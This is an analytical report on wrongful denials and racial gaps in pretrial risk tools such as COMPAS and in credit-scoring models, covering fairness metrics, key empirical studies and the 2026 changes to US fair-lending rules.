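New York City's tool also adds up points, but the total leads to a recommendation about release itself. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) describes recommendations ranging from release without conditions to "not recommended for release". A score that is too high can contribute to a person being jailed.

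### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about wrongful denials concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, had arrested in 2013 and 2014. Broward's courts used the scores in decisions about pretrial release. The journalists checked who faced new charges within two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending:

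| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score (wrongful denials) | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score (mistaken grants) | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Wrongful denial rate | 45% | 23% |
| Mistaken grant rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher scores that were wrong | 37% | 41% |

Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. Among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who did to have a low one.

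Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had divided by the wrong totals, because a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and sees only the score. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a higher score was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. Northpointe's show how far a judge can trust a high score, while ProPublica's show how likely the tool is to misjudge a defendant who would not reoffend. Chouldechova's identity explains why the two measures diverge when 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend. Long's argument about unequal error rates supports Northpointe's position.

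At ProPublica's cutoff, the signed errors average −0.07 for Black defendants and +0.05 for white defendants, which means the labels overpredicted reoffending among Black defendants and underpredicted it among white defendants. A higher cutoff would have labeled fewer people in both groups as likely to reoffend.

A mistake in the data also affects these averages. In 2019 Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, so the file contained over 40% too many reoffenders. The error rates hardly change when he corrects this, because each one uses only reoffenders or only non-reoffenders, but the signed errors combine the two. If the surplus was 40% in both racial groups, removing it would change the signed errors to about −0.13 for Black defendants and −0.01 for white defendants. The labels would no longer appear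 to underpredict reoffending by white defendants, but the gap between the racial groups would be about as large as before.

The dispute is also less about bail than it seems, because a bail judge is concerned with the months before trial and ProPublica tested reoffending over two years. A defendant rated high risk who first reoffended after the case ended counts in the table as a correct prediction, although jailing that person before trial would not have prevented the crime. Broward's defendants had a separate COMPAS score for missing court, which ProPublica didn't test.

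Outsiders can't check how COMPAS calculates its scores, as they can with the points above. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the national association of pretrial agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who complained in 2018 that COMPAS's owner refuses to share the factors and weights. NAPSA recommends transparent, not-for-profit tools supported by local evidence.

### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

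Selective labels prevent a court from counting its own wrongful denials. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) address this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, using 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. They apply the same method to the judges' own decisions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022).

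New York's judges work bail hearings on a rotating schedule, so judges in the same court at around the same time see similar defendants. If one of these judges released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a fair estimate of the rate for all defendants, including those other judges jail.

No judge releases every defendant, but some come close. The online appendix to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses judges who release 90% of defendants to set limits on the share who would commit misconduct if everyone were released. About 27.7% of all white defendants before such a judge are released and then commit misconduct. If none of the jailed 10% would have done so, the true rate is 27.7%, and if all of them would have, it is 37.7%. For Black defendants, the limits are 34.9% and 44.9%.

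Arnold and colleagues get a single figure for each group by plotting the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extending the curve to a release rate of 100%. Their preferred curve gives misconduct rates of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

To judge an algorithm, they also need the share of each group that it would release and that would then commit misconduct. They estimate this by extending a second curve in the same way. Let μ be a group's misconduct rate, t the share that the algorithm would release, and ρ the share that it would release and that would commit misconduct. Then:

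mistaken grant rate = ρ / μ

wrongful denial rate = 1 − (t − ρ) / (1 − μ)

For white defendants ρ is 0.226, so the mistaken grant rate is 0.226/0.346, or 65%. This calculation doesn't require knowing what any particular jailed defendant would have done if released.

### An algorithm and the judges compared

Arnold and colleagues trained their algorithm on released defendants, using their charges and criminal records but not their race, ethnicity or gender. They set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges.

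The model would release white defendants at a rate 10.4 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Part of that gap reflects different rates of misconduct. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential (whether they would commit misconduct if released), the gap is 7.9 points. The abstract rounds this to 8 points and puts it at 77% of the raw gap, though the figures in the text give 76%. For a simpler model resembling the Public Safety Assessment, the raw gap is 9.1 points, and the gap among defendants with the same misconduct potential is 6.7.

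After adjusting for court and time, the judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 4.2 points, or 62% of the total. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges favoured white defendants by this second measure. Closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,609 more Black defendants a year, or jailing that many more white defendants.

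Both headline figures average over the two directions of error. Arnold and colleagues take the gap in release rates among people who would avoid misconduct and the gap among people who would commit it, and weight each by the size of that population. Their estimates imply this breakdown:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial rate, algorithm | 15% | 17% |
| Wrongful denial rate, judges | 14% | 17% |
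| Mistaken grant rate, algorithm | 65% | 49% |
| Mistaken grant rate, judges | 59% | 52% |
| Share of detentions that were wrongful, algorithm | 44% | 30% |
| Share of detentions that were wrongful, judges | 40% | 31% |

Most of the algorithm's gap comes from mistaken grants. The gap is 2.5 points before rounding among the roughly 61% of defendants who would avoid misconduct, and 16.5 points among the other 39%, who would commit it. The weighted average is 0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 16.5, or about 8 points, and mistaken grants account for about 6.5 of those.

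In the shorter published version of the algorithm study, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) report that only the larger of these gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero at the city's actual release rate. A team that used equal opportunity, and so compared only wrongful denials, might have found nothing wrong. (The 2020 version attaches the name "equality of opportunity" to the false negative rate, which here is the mistaken grant rate. The 2021 version corrects this.)

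The estimated risk of a new arrest for a violent crime is only 1.4% for both groups, and most of the people in the "mistaken grant" rows would miss a court date or have a non-violent arrest. If Stevenson and Mayson are right that a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, jail would often do these people more harm than it prevented, so giving white defendants more of the benefit of the doubt is a real advantage. Someone who cares mainly about wrongful denials could reply that there is not much wrong, because the algorithm's main fault is giving white defendants too much leniency and nobody has a right to a mistaken release. That argument would be persuasive if misconduct always meant serious crime.

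The last two rows of the table show the same conflict as the COMPAS dispute. Of the people whom the algorithm would jail, 44% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants would have avoided misconduct, so white defendants are treated worse by Northpointe's kind of measure. Arnold and colleagues describe the estimates for jailed defendants as noisy, but a gap in this direction is expected when a single threshold is applied to two groups with different risks. Supporters of a single threshold, such as Corbett-Davies and Goel, would not call the 8-point gap discrimination.

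Arnold and colleagues start from American law on disparate impact, which covers practices that harm a protected group without good reason, whatever the intention. In their reading of the cases, courts compare people who are in fact equally qualified, which in bail means people with the same misconduct potential. By this standard, even accurate predictions can discriminate. They accept that a gap in how equally qualified people from different groups are treated might not be enough to win a case, since a court could also ask whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap.

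### What the estimates depend on

The method works only if judges see comparable defendants. Arnold and colleagues found little connection between a judge's leniency and the defendants' records, although the test result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual cutoff for concern. The method also requires that judges affect defendants' misconduct only by releasing or jailing them. That is hard to test, but bail judges make just one decision in each case.

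The extended curve is the most obvious weak point because it describes a hypothetical judge. To check the method, Arnold and colleagues extended a curve for predicted misconduct, which they could also calculate for jailed defendants. The result was close to the true average prediction for both groups. The limits based on judges who release 90% of defendants don't depend on extending the curve past that point, and they put the judges' gap between 3.5 and 7.3 points. With white defendants' misconduct rate at 34.6%, Black defendants' rate would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear.

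A harder problem is that courts and judges change over time. When Arnold and colleagues allowed each judge's behaviour to change differently, the estimated gap stayed between 2.7 and 4.6 points, but the estimates became too imprecise to rule out zero.

The separate estimates for each type of error are much less reliable than their average. Using a straight line instead of the preferred curve lowers Black defendants' estimated misconduct rate from 43.6% to 40.0%. This implies that more of the jailed Black defendants would have avoided misconduct, so the judges' wrongful denial rate for Black defendants rises from 17% to 22%. Across the three curves in the appendix, the racial gap ranges from 2.7 to 6.6 points for wrongful denials and from 3.3 to 6.6 points for mistaken grants. The two gaps tend to move in opposite directions, so their average ranges only from 4.2 to 5.4 points. Arnold and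 colleagues have good evidence that judges treated Black defendants more harshly, but much weaker evidence about which error was responsible.

Selective labels had a fairly small effect in the New York study. Measuring the algorithm's gap only among released defendants gives a figure 1.2 points lower than the full estimate. Judges released 73% of the defendants, and a stricter court would have more missing outcomes, so the effect there could be larger.

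### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Arnold and colleagues can estimate who would have been arrested again, but not who would have committed a new crime, so uneven policing can distort their results.

Suppose that 30 out of 100 defendants in each group would commit a crime if released. A court jails 15 of those 30 and 15 of the other 70, whichever group they belong to. Police would catch two thirds of the Black offenders but only one third of the white ones. If an auditor could see every arrest that would have happened, the results would be:

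| | True figures, either group | Arrest data, Black defendants | Arrest data, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the favourable outcome | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Of these, jailed | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrongful denial rate | 21% | 25% | 28% |
| Mistaken grant rate | 15/30 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |

The court treats both groups identically, yet it seems to wrongly jail white defendants more often. This is because offenders whom police would miss are counted as people who would not reoffend, and they are more common among white defendants. Mistaken grants of bail look equally common in both groups because the chance of arrest doesn't depend on whom the court jails. If the court were harsher on Black defendants, the same distortion would hide some of the harm. Arnold and colleagues therefore think their figure for the judges may be a lower bound.

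Police can also arrest people who have committed no crime. If a court jails someone who would have been arrested without committing a crime, the detention counts as correct in the data.

Counting only missed court dates as misconduct avoids some of these problems. When Arnold and colleagues do this, the judges' gap is 5.1 points, slightly larger than before. This is arguably the better test for New York, since state law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would appear. But courts also have discretion over which absences count. Multnomah County counts an absence only if the judge issues a warrant, and Lovins and Magnuson suggest that courts' tolerance of absences affects the results in felony cases.

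### Taking the gap out of the scores

The disparate impact argument is stronger if a better rule is available, and Arnold and colleagues try to build one in their 2024 paper. They start with an ordinary points-style model with 12 inputs, such as prior felony convictions. Its risk scores are 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

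Each input's contribution to this gap is its weight multiplied by the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. Suppose an earlier felony conviction adds 8 percentage points to the predicted risk and is 10 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who would behave the same way. That input then adds 0.8 percentage points to the gap. Arnold and colleagues subtract the racial difference from each input and fit the model again, which removes the gap in average scores. When they turn the new scores into yes-or-no recommendations, only modest gaps remain.

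The corrected model's squared error was also 12.1% lower than the ordinary model's, which Arnold and colleagues call a "free lunch". But the error is lower only in comparison with a model that ignores selective labels. Correcting for the missing outcomes alone lowered it by about 12.5%, and removing the gap then raised it slightly.

A court might also object that the corrected model has to use each defendant's race, because it adjusts only Black defendants' inputs. Arnold and colleagues note in the 2020 study that the US Constitution forbids intentionally treating equally qualified Black and white defendants differently. They would presumably reply that the ordinary model already has that effect. The correction is also affected by any flaw in the outcome data, so if police arrest Black defendants more readily, it will remove too little of the disparity.

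### How pretrial tools stand now

Local testing of pretrial tools has become routine. According to Sacramento County Probation's *Sacramento PSA Validation* (2022), a California law, SB 36, required every pretrial agency with a risk tool to validate it by July 2021 and regularly after that. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests the PSA on 4,570 cases in South Dakota, and the New Mexico study covers the whole state.

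Lovins and Magnuson's report on Multnomah County, from January 2026, gives a good idea of what these studies measure. They followed 7,077 people from a first assessment to the end of the case. In the lowest group for new arrests, 7.5% had one, compared with 32.4% in the highest. For missed court dates, the figures were 14.5% and 43.2%. The scores do sort people by risk, but even in the highest group for new arrests, about two thirds of people had none. A court that jailed that whole group to prevent new arrests would be wrong about most of them. (The monitoring may have prevented some arrests, in which case the underlying risk is higher.)

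The violence flag did much worse. Of the people with the flag, 10.1% had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of the rest. Multnomah County already leaves the flag out of its reports to judges. Lovins and Magnuson support this and recommend that the county keep using the other scores.

Lovins and Magnuson's main evidence on race is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scores would give 0.5. For new arrests, the AUC was 0.646 for white defendants, 0.627 for Black defendants and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants. For missed court dates, it was 0.630, 0.607 and 0.635, respectively. They conclude that the tool works comparably well across the three groups.

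The AUC doesn't depend on the direction of errors. If the county added a point to every Black defendant's score, Black defendants would face more monitoring for the same behaviour, but their order relative to each other wouldn't change, so neither would their AUC. The report's charts of actual outcomes by score and race are more useful here, because they could show that the same score corresponds to different risks for different groups. But some of the bars represent very few people, and the report gives no wrongful denial rates.

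Most counties would struggle to calculate those rates. Advancing Pretrial, a website about pretrial policy, summarises a test of the same tool in Pierce County, Washington. In that sample, 36% of people stayed in jail and so have no recorded outcomes. Comparing strict and lenient judges could help in principle, but the sample had only 6,437 bookings, about 1% as many cases as Arnold and colleagues had for New York.

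## Lending: borrowers wrongly predicted to default

Lenders can check for wrongful denials more easily than bail courts can. No one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, but a rejected loan applicant usually has a credit card or a car loan, and credit bureaus record whether they keep up the payments. Researchers use these records to estimate how many good borrowers lenders turn away, although paying a credit card bill isn't quite the same as repaying a mortgage.

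### Naming the errors

A wrongful denial is a false negative if repayment is coded as 1 and a false positive if default is coded as 1. Both conventions are common in lending, sometimes in the same paper. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of American mortgages, counts an approved borrower who repays as a true positive when describing its accuracy curves, but a footnote in the same section defines a positive as a default.

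*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, codes repayment as 1 so that "positive" also means beneficial. But one passage defines false negatives as "defaulters mistakenly identified as non-defaulters", who are false positives under that coding.

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) labels default as 1, so its "false negatives" are loans granted to people who defaulted. It examines why the model made this mistake about high earners even though the model had no access to their incomes. The loan's interest rate contributed nearly four times as much as any other input to making these defaulters look safe. High-income defaulters had a median rate of 14.49%, compared with 15.31% for low-income defaulters. Human underwriters had expected high earners to be safer and charged them lower rates, and the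 model learned to treat a low rate as a sign of safety. A reader who assumed that 1 meant repayment would mistake these defaulters for high earners whom the model had wrongly turned down.

### Equal opportunity and credit scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity as a fairness metric and used lending to illustrate it. Their data covered 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people classed as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 18% of people at that score defaulted on some account. (Their chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was much lower, about 2%.)

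Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, which makes a mistaken grant 82/18, or about 4.6, times as expensive as a wrongful denial. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% avoid default | 100% |
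| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% avoid default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who wouldn't default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this. Equal opportunity set each group's threshold between its profit-maximising and demographic parity thresholds.

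Equal opportunity usually lowers the threshold for Black applicants and raises it for white applicants. To approve good Black borrowers at the same rate as good white borrowers, the lender has to make some loans that lose money on average. It can reduce the loss by also raising the threshold for white applicants a little, because that lowers the rate it has to match. The most profitable solution therefore tends to involve some levelling down, in which a few good white borrowers are denied loans they would otherwise have received.

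Equalised odds costs more because it prevents the lender from using its better predictions for white applicants. The lender has to treat every group as inaccurately as the group whose scores predict worst. To do this, it approves some applicants with scores between two thresholds only with a certain probability.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly because of the incentives it gives lenders. A lender that maximises profit may not bother to identify the good borrowers in a small group, who are then refused loans. If it has to approve good borrowers at the same rate in every group, poor predictions cost it money, and it can respond by collecting better data. But Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also makes loans easier to get for minority applicants who will default, so the lender isn't the only one harmed by poor predictions.

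### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson measured how much worse the predictions are for some groups. They matched the credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 with property deeds, marketing data and information about lenders. They treated a credit check by a mortgage lender as an application, and counted it as a rejection if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters. This method would also count people who changed their minds as rejected.

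Blattner and Nelson estimated how risky the rejected applicants were by checking whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on record. This approach has a weakness, because a rejection can affect how people manage their other debts. For example, someone who can't refinance an expensive mortgage may then miss card payments, which would make the rejection look correct.

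The study tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others. It was 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. (Blattner and Nelson inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income.)

Unlike the AUC, the paper's model of a lender's decision shows which way the errors go. As in Kelley's formula for test scores, the lender's best estimate gives a weight of ρ to the lender's information about the applicant (the "signal") and 1 − ρ to the average for the applicant's group. The weight ρ is larger when the information is more precise.

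Suppose a lender requires an estimated creditworthiness score of at least 80, and an applicant with a signal of 90 belongs to a group that averages 50. If ρ is 0.8, the estimate is 82 and the applicant gets the loan. If ρ is 0.5, the estimate is 70 and the applicant doesn't.

Noise has the opposite effect in a group that averages 85. An applicant with a signal of 75 gets an estimate of 77 when ρ is 0.8 but 80 when ρ is 0.5, so the lender approves the applicant only when the information is noisier. About 35% of minority applicants and of low-income applicants got mortgages in the study, compared with over half of other applicants. The first case is therefore probably closer to their situation, and noise mostly hurts the good borrowers among them.

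### What better information would change

Blattner and Nelson also estimated how risky borrowers at the edge of approval were, using the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in lower-income areas. Regulators examine banks' compliance at regular intervals, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. If a bank makes 10 extra loans at that time and has 3 extra defaults, the default rate among borrowers who barely qualify is 30%.

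The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard, those who barely qualified should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who barely qualified. Blattner and Nelson found no sign of that, so the lenders' information seems a better explanation for the errors than prejudice.

They estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points, about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from fewer "inefficient rejections". For low-income applicants, equal precision would narrow the gap by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also reveal more of the bad risks that lenders now approve. The low-income estimate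 is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

Blattner and Nelson count a rejection as inefficient if the lender would have approved the applicant had it known their true probability of default, whereas a wrongful denial is the rejection of someone who would in fact have repaid. The bank in the earlier example gave 30 blue applicants a score of 0.4 and rejected them all. If each of them really had a 40% chance of repaying, none of the rejections was inefficient, even though 12 of the applicants would have repaid. If instead 10 of them had an 80% chance and 20 had a 20% chance, the bank made 10 inefficient rejections, including 2 of people who would have defaulted.

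This measure avoids much of Long's objection to comparing error rates. A group's wrongful denial rate can be high just because more of its members are close to the threshold, but an inefficient rejection happens only when the lender lacks information about the applicant's risk.

Blattner and Nelson then looked for the source of the noise. They trained one model on all 364,979 applicants, then a separate model for each group, and then a model that gave more weight to the smaller group's records. Separate models and reweighting made almost no difference to the gap in accuracy. Differences in what credit files contain explained 46–53% of it. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

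A better algorithm therefore can't do much about this part of the problem. People who struggle to get credit also struggle to build the credit history they need to qualify for it, so wrongful denials can contribute to later ones. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, didn't narrow the gap either.

### Separate thresholds for lower-income areas

If better data aren't available, a lender could accept lower scores from the group it predicts less well. Meursault and colleagues tested this for neighbourhoods where the median income is less than 80% of that in the surrounding metropolitan area. Using a national sample of credit files from 2000 to 2021, they predicted whether people would fall 90 days behind on any account within two years. Like the bank in earlier examples, their hypothetical lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan.

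Meursault and colleagues compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the mistakes of the previous ones. With XGBoost and the most profitable single threshold, the lender wrongly denied 15% of creditworthy people in lower-income areas and 9% in other areas. Lowering the threshold for lower-income areas reduced the wrongful denial rate there to about 9%. Unlike Hardt and colleagues, Meursault and colleagues kept the threshold for other areas the same, so nobody in those areas lost a loan.

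The change cost the lender about 0.6% of its profits and raised the share of people in lower-income areas who were mistakenly granted loans from 2.3% to 4.1%. Meursault and colleagues also report that the share who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, but this doesn't fit their other results. An increase that large would mean the wrongful denial rate fell by at least 10 percentage points, but the gap was only 6 points in the period they illustrate. It would also mean more than five extra good loans for each extra default, which would raise the lender's profits. A starting share of about 64% would fit better, with about 2.5 extra good loans for each extra default.

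A lender that switches to a better model can offset the cost of using separate thresholds. XGBoost with separate thresholds earned slightly more than logistic regression with one threshold, and it cut the gap in approval rates for creditworthy people from 7 percentage points to zero. In the journal version of *One threshold doesn't fit all*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of equal access. This is a good argument for introducing the two together, but a lender that already uses the better model would still lose money by adding separate thresholds.

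Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* describes a similar method, which sets thresholds for subgroups after a model makes its predictions. Even a version designed mainly for performance reduced disparities by about 31%.

Better models don't always treat groups more equally, though. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of loans defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive attributes such as ethnicity. These were the main results for a marginalised group that Alcarva defined by ethnicity and economic status:

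| Model | AUC | Ratio of the two groups' approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model can't easily work out people's group from its predictions. The resulting model was still more accurate than logistic regression and met the four-fifths standard for approvals. Reweighting the training data instead raised the approval ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points.

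Alcarva also reports an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165 for the logistic regression. If repayment is coded as 1, the model approved good borrowers from the marginalised group 16.5 percentage points less often than other good borrowers. Raising the approval ratio to 0.84 doesn't necessarily close that gap, because a lender can also raise the ratio by approving people who will default.

### When extra loans hurt the borrowers

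A lower threshold helps a group only if its members benefit from the extra loans. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* points out that a default can lead to aggressive debt collection and court action. A default can also lower the borrower's credit score so much that they struggle to borrow again. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models when these losses outweigh the gains.

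In one model, a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default. Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100. If the borrower repays with probability p, the average change in score is 50p − 100(1 − p), which is above zero when p is more than two thirds. A bank that gains 100 on a good loan and loses 400 on a bad one profits on average only when p is above 0.80. Applicants with p between two thirds and 0.80 would therefore benefit on average from loans that lose the bank money on average.

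Suppose a group has 100 members. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 40 have a 75% chance and 40 have a 40% chance, so 64 would repay if everyone got a loan. As the bank lowers its threshold, the results are:

| Who gets a loan | Wrongful denial rate | Bank's profit | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 safest people | 72% | 1,000 | +7 |
| Also the 40 with a 75% chance | 25% | 0 | +12 |
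| Also 20 of those with a 40% chance | 13% | −4,000 | +4 |
| Everyone | 0% | −8,000 | −4 |

The wrongful denial rate falls with every step, but only the first raises the group's average credit score. After the second step, the average is lower than it would be if the bank maximised its profit, which Liu and colleagues call "relative harm". After the third, when everyone gets a loan, the average falls, which they call "active harm".

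The corrected Philadelphia figures suggest that a real policy might come close to the point where extra loans start to hurt borrowers. If there are 2.5 extra good loans for each extra default, about 71% of the extra borrowers repay. That is too low for the bank in this example but just high enough to raise the borrowers' scores on average. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points instead of 100, the extra loans would lower the group's average score.

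Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than a borrower needs for their score to rise on average. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can both lower the average score. This risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less money by lending too much to that group than by turning away profitable customers in the larger one. Equal opportunity is often more cautious than demographic parity, but neither gives better results in every case.

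Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the group it should protect. Suppose that 30 of 100 blue applicants are certain to repay and 70 are certain to default. Among 100 orange applicants, 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 60% chance. The bank approves the 30 blue applicants who will repay and the 50 orange applicants with a 90% chance. It wrongly denies no blue applicants, even though that group seems disadvantaged because it gets fewer loans, while 30 of the 75 good orange borrowers are denied. The cheapest way to equalise the rates of wrongful denial is to reject 12 of the 30 blue applicants who are certain to repay.

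The case for extra lending is stronger when the bank systematically underestimates a group's scores. Liu and colleagues show that such a bank lends too little to the group, whether it only maximises profit or also follows demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors also make the bank underestimate how many good borrowers it approves. In the table, a bank that mistook the people with a 75% chance for worse risks might never consider lending to them, although they would gain from a loan. If the bank overestimates the group, it may already be lending past the point where loans help, in which case lowering the threshold further would do more harm.

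The model covers only a single round of loans and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant's credit score, so it counts the harm of a wrongful denial only as a missed chance to improve. It also uses credit scores to measure welfare, but they don't capture the harm to someone who loses a home. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could drop the fairness metric and directly maximise the group's average improvement, within a limit on lost profit. A bank prepared to give up 1,000 in profit would choose the second row of the table. It would need a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower, which is harder to get than a default rate.

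### What US fair-lending law measures

In the United States, two federal laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing, including mortgages. Both prohibit disparate treatment, such as setting a higher threshold for applicants of one race. Regulators have also used them against disparate impact, which doesn't require intent to discriminate. A lender could defend a policy with such an impact by showing that the business needed it and that no less discriminatory alternative would work.

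Anyone bringing a disparate impact claim must first show a disparity, and what counts as one depends on the metric. According to *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024), official guidance, enforcement and private lawsuits have focused on approval rates and loan terms, with little attention to whether lenders identify creditworthy people equally well in each group, which the paper calls equal validity.

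In the original loan example, the bank approves 36 of 60 orange applicants and 12 of 40 blue ones, so it could equalise the rates by approving 12 more blue applicants. All 12 would repay if the bank found the ones it had wrongly denied, but about 7 would default if it chose at random from the 28 it had rejected. The approval gap would be zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the additional borrowers can repay. Caro and colleagues warn that a lender could satisfy the traditional test by approving people at random, leaving some of them with debts they can't repay.

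More accurate predictions can also widen an approval gap, if they show that more people in one group are bad risks. Caro and colleagues would let regulators weigh equal approvals against equal validity, where validity is how closely scores track repayment. Neither measure depends on the direction of the errors, so a regulator who wanted to know whether good borrowers were being denied loans would still need each group's wrongful denial rate.

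The separate thresholds in the Philadelphia study raise a different legal problem. A lender can't set thresholds by race, as Hardt and colleagues do in their example. Meursault and colleagues think it is unclear whether a lender may set them by neighbourhood, since neighbourhood often correlates with race. They suggest testing the idea in "special purpose credit programs", which the credit act allows for people who would otherwise be unlikely to get loans. A lender has to show the need for such a program and write a plan for it.

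### The 2026 change to the federal rules

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published major changes to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The changes took effect on 21 July. The CFPB removed all references to the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and added a statement that the act does not provide for it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Under the CFPB's interpretation, a gap between groups in approvals or wrongful denials no longer violates the act by itself.

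The CFPB also put new limits on special purpose credit programs. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the changes, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the limits practically eliminate such programs at for-profit lenders. If so, commercial banks have lost the most promising legal way to try separate thresholds.

The CFPB's reading may not survive in court. A former CFPB official told American Banker, in *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, that the bureau's leaders believe the credit act lacks wording found in other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act. Appeals courts have never clearly settled the question, according to *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul*, an analysis by the law firm Husch Blackwell. One court expressly declined to answer it, while older decisions from another accepted that courts may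 consider the effects of a lender's practices.

Opponents have brought at least two lawsuits. In May, two fair-housing organisations and two firms that test lenders' models for bias sued in Washington, DC. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and didn't follow the required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The two firms have a commercial interest in the outcome because they expect to lose business from lenders that no longer have to test their models. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts. It challenges the changes on disparate impact, special purpose programs and discouraging people from applying, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' side, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*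 (2026).

National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* overstates the change to the law as a whole when it reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. Some states also prohibit disparate impact in lending. Husch Blackwell adds that banks still have duties under the Community Reinvestment Act, and that bank regulators have their own fair-lending examination procedures. The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing unrelated to housing.

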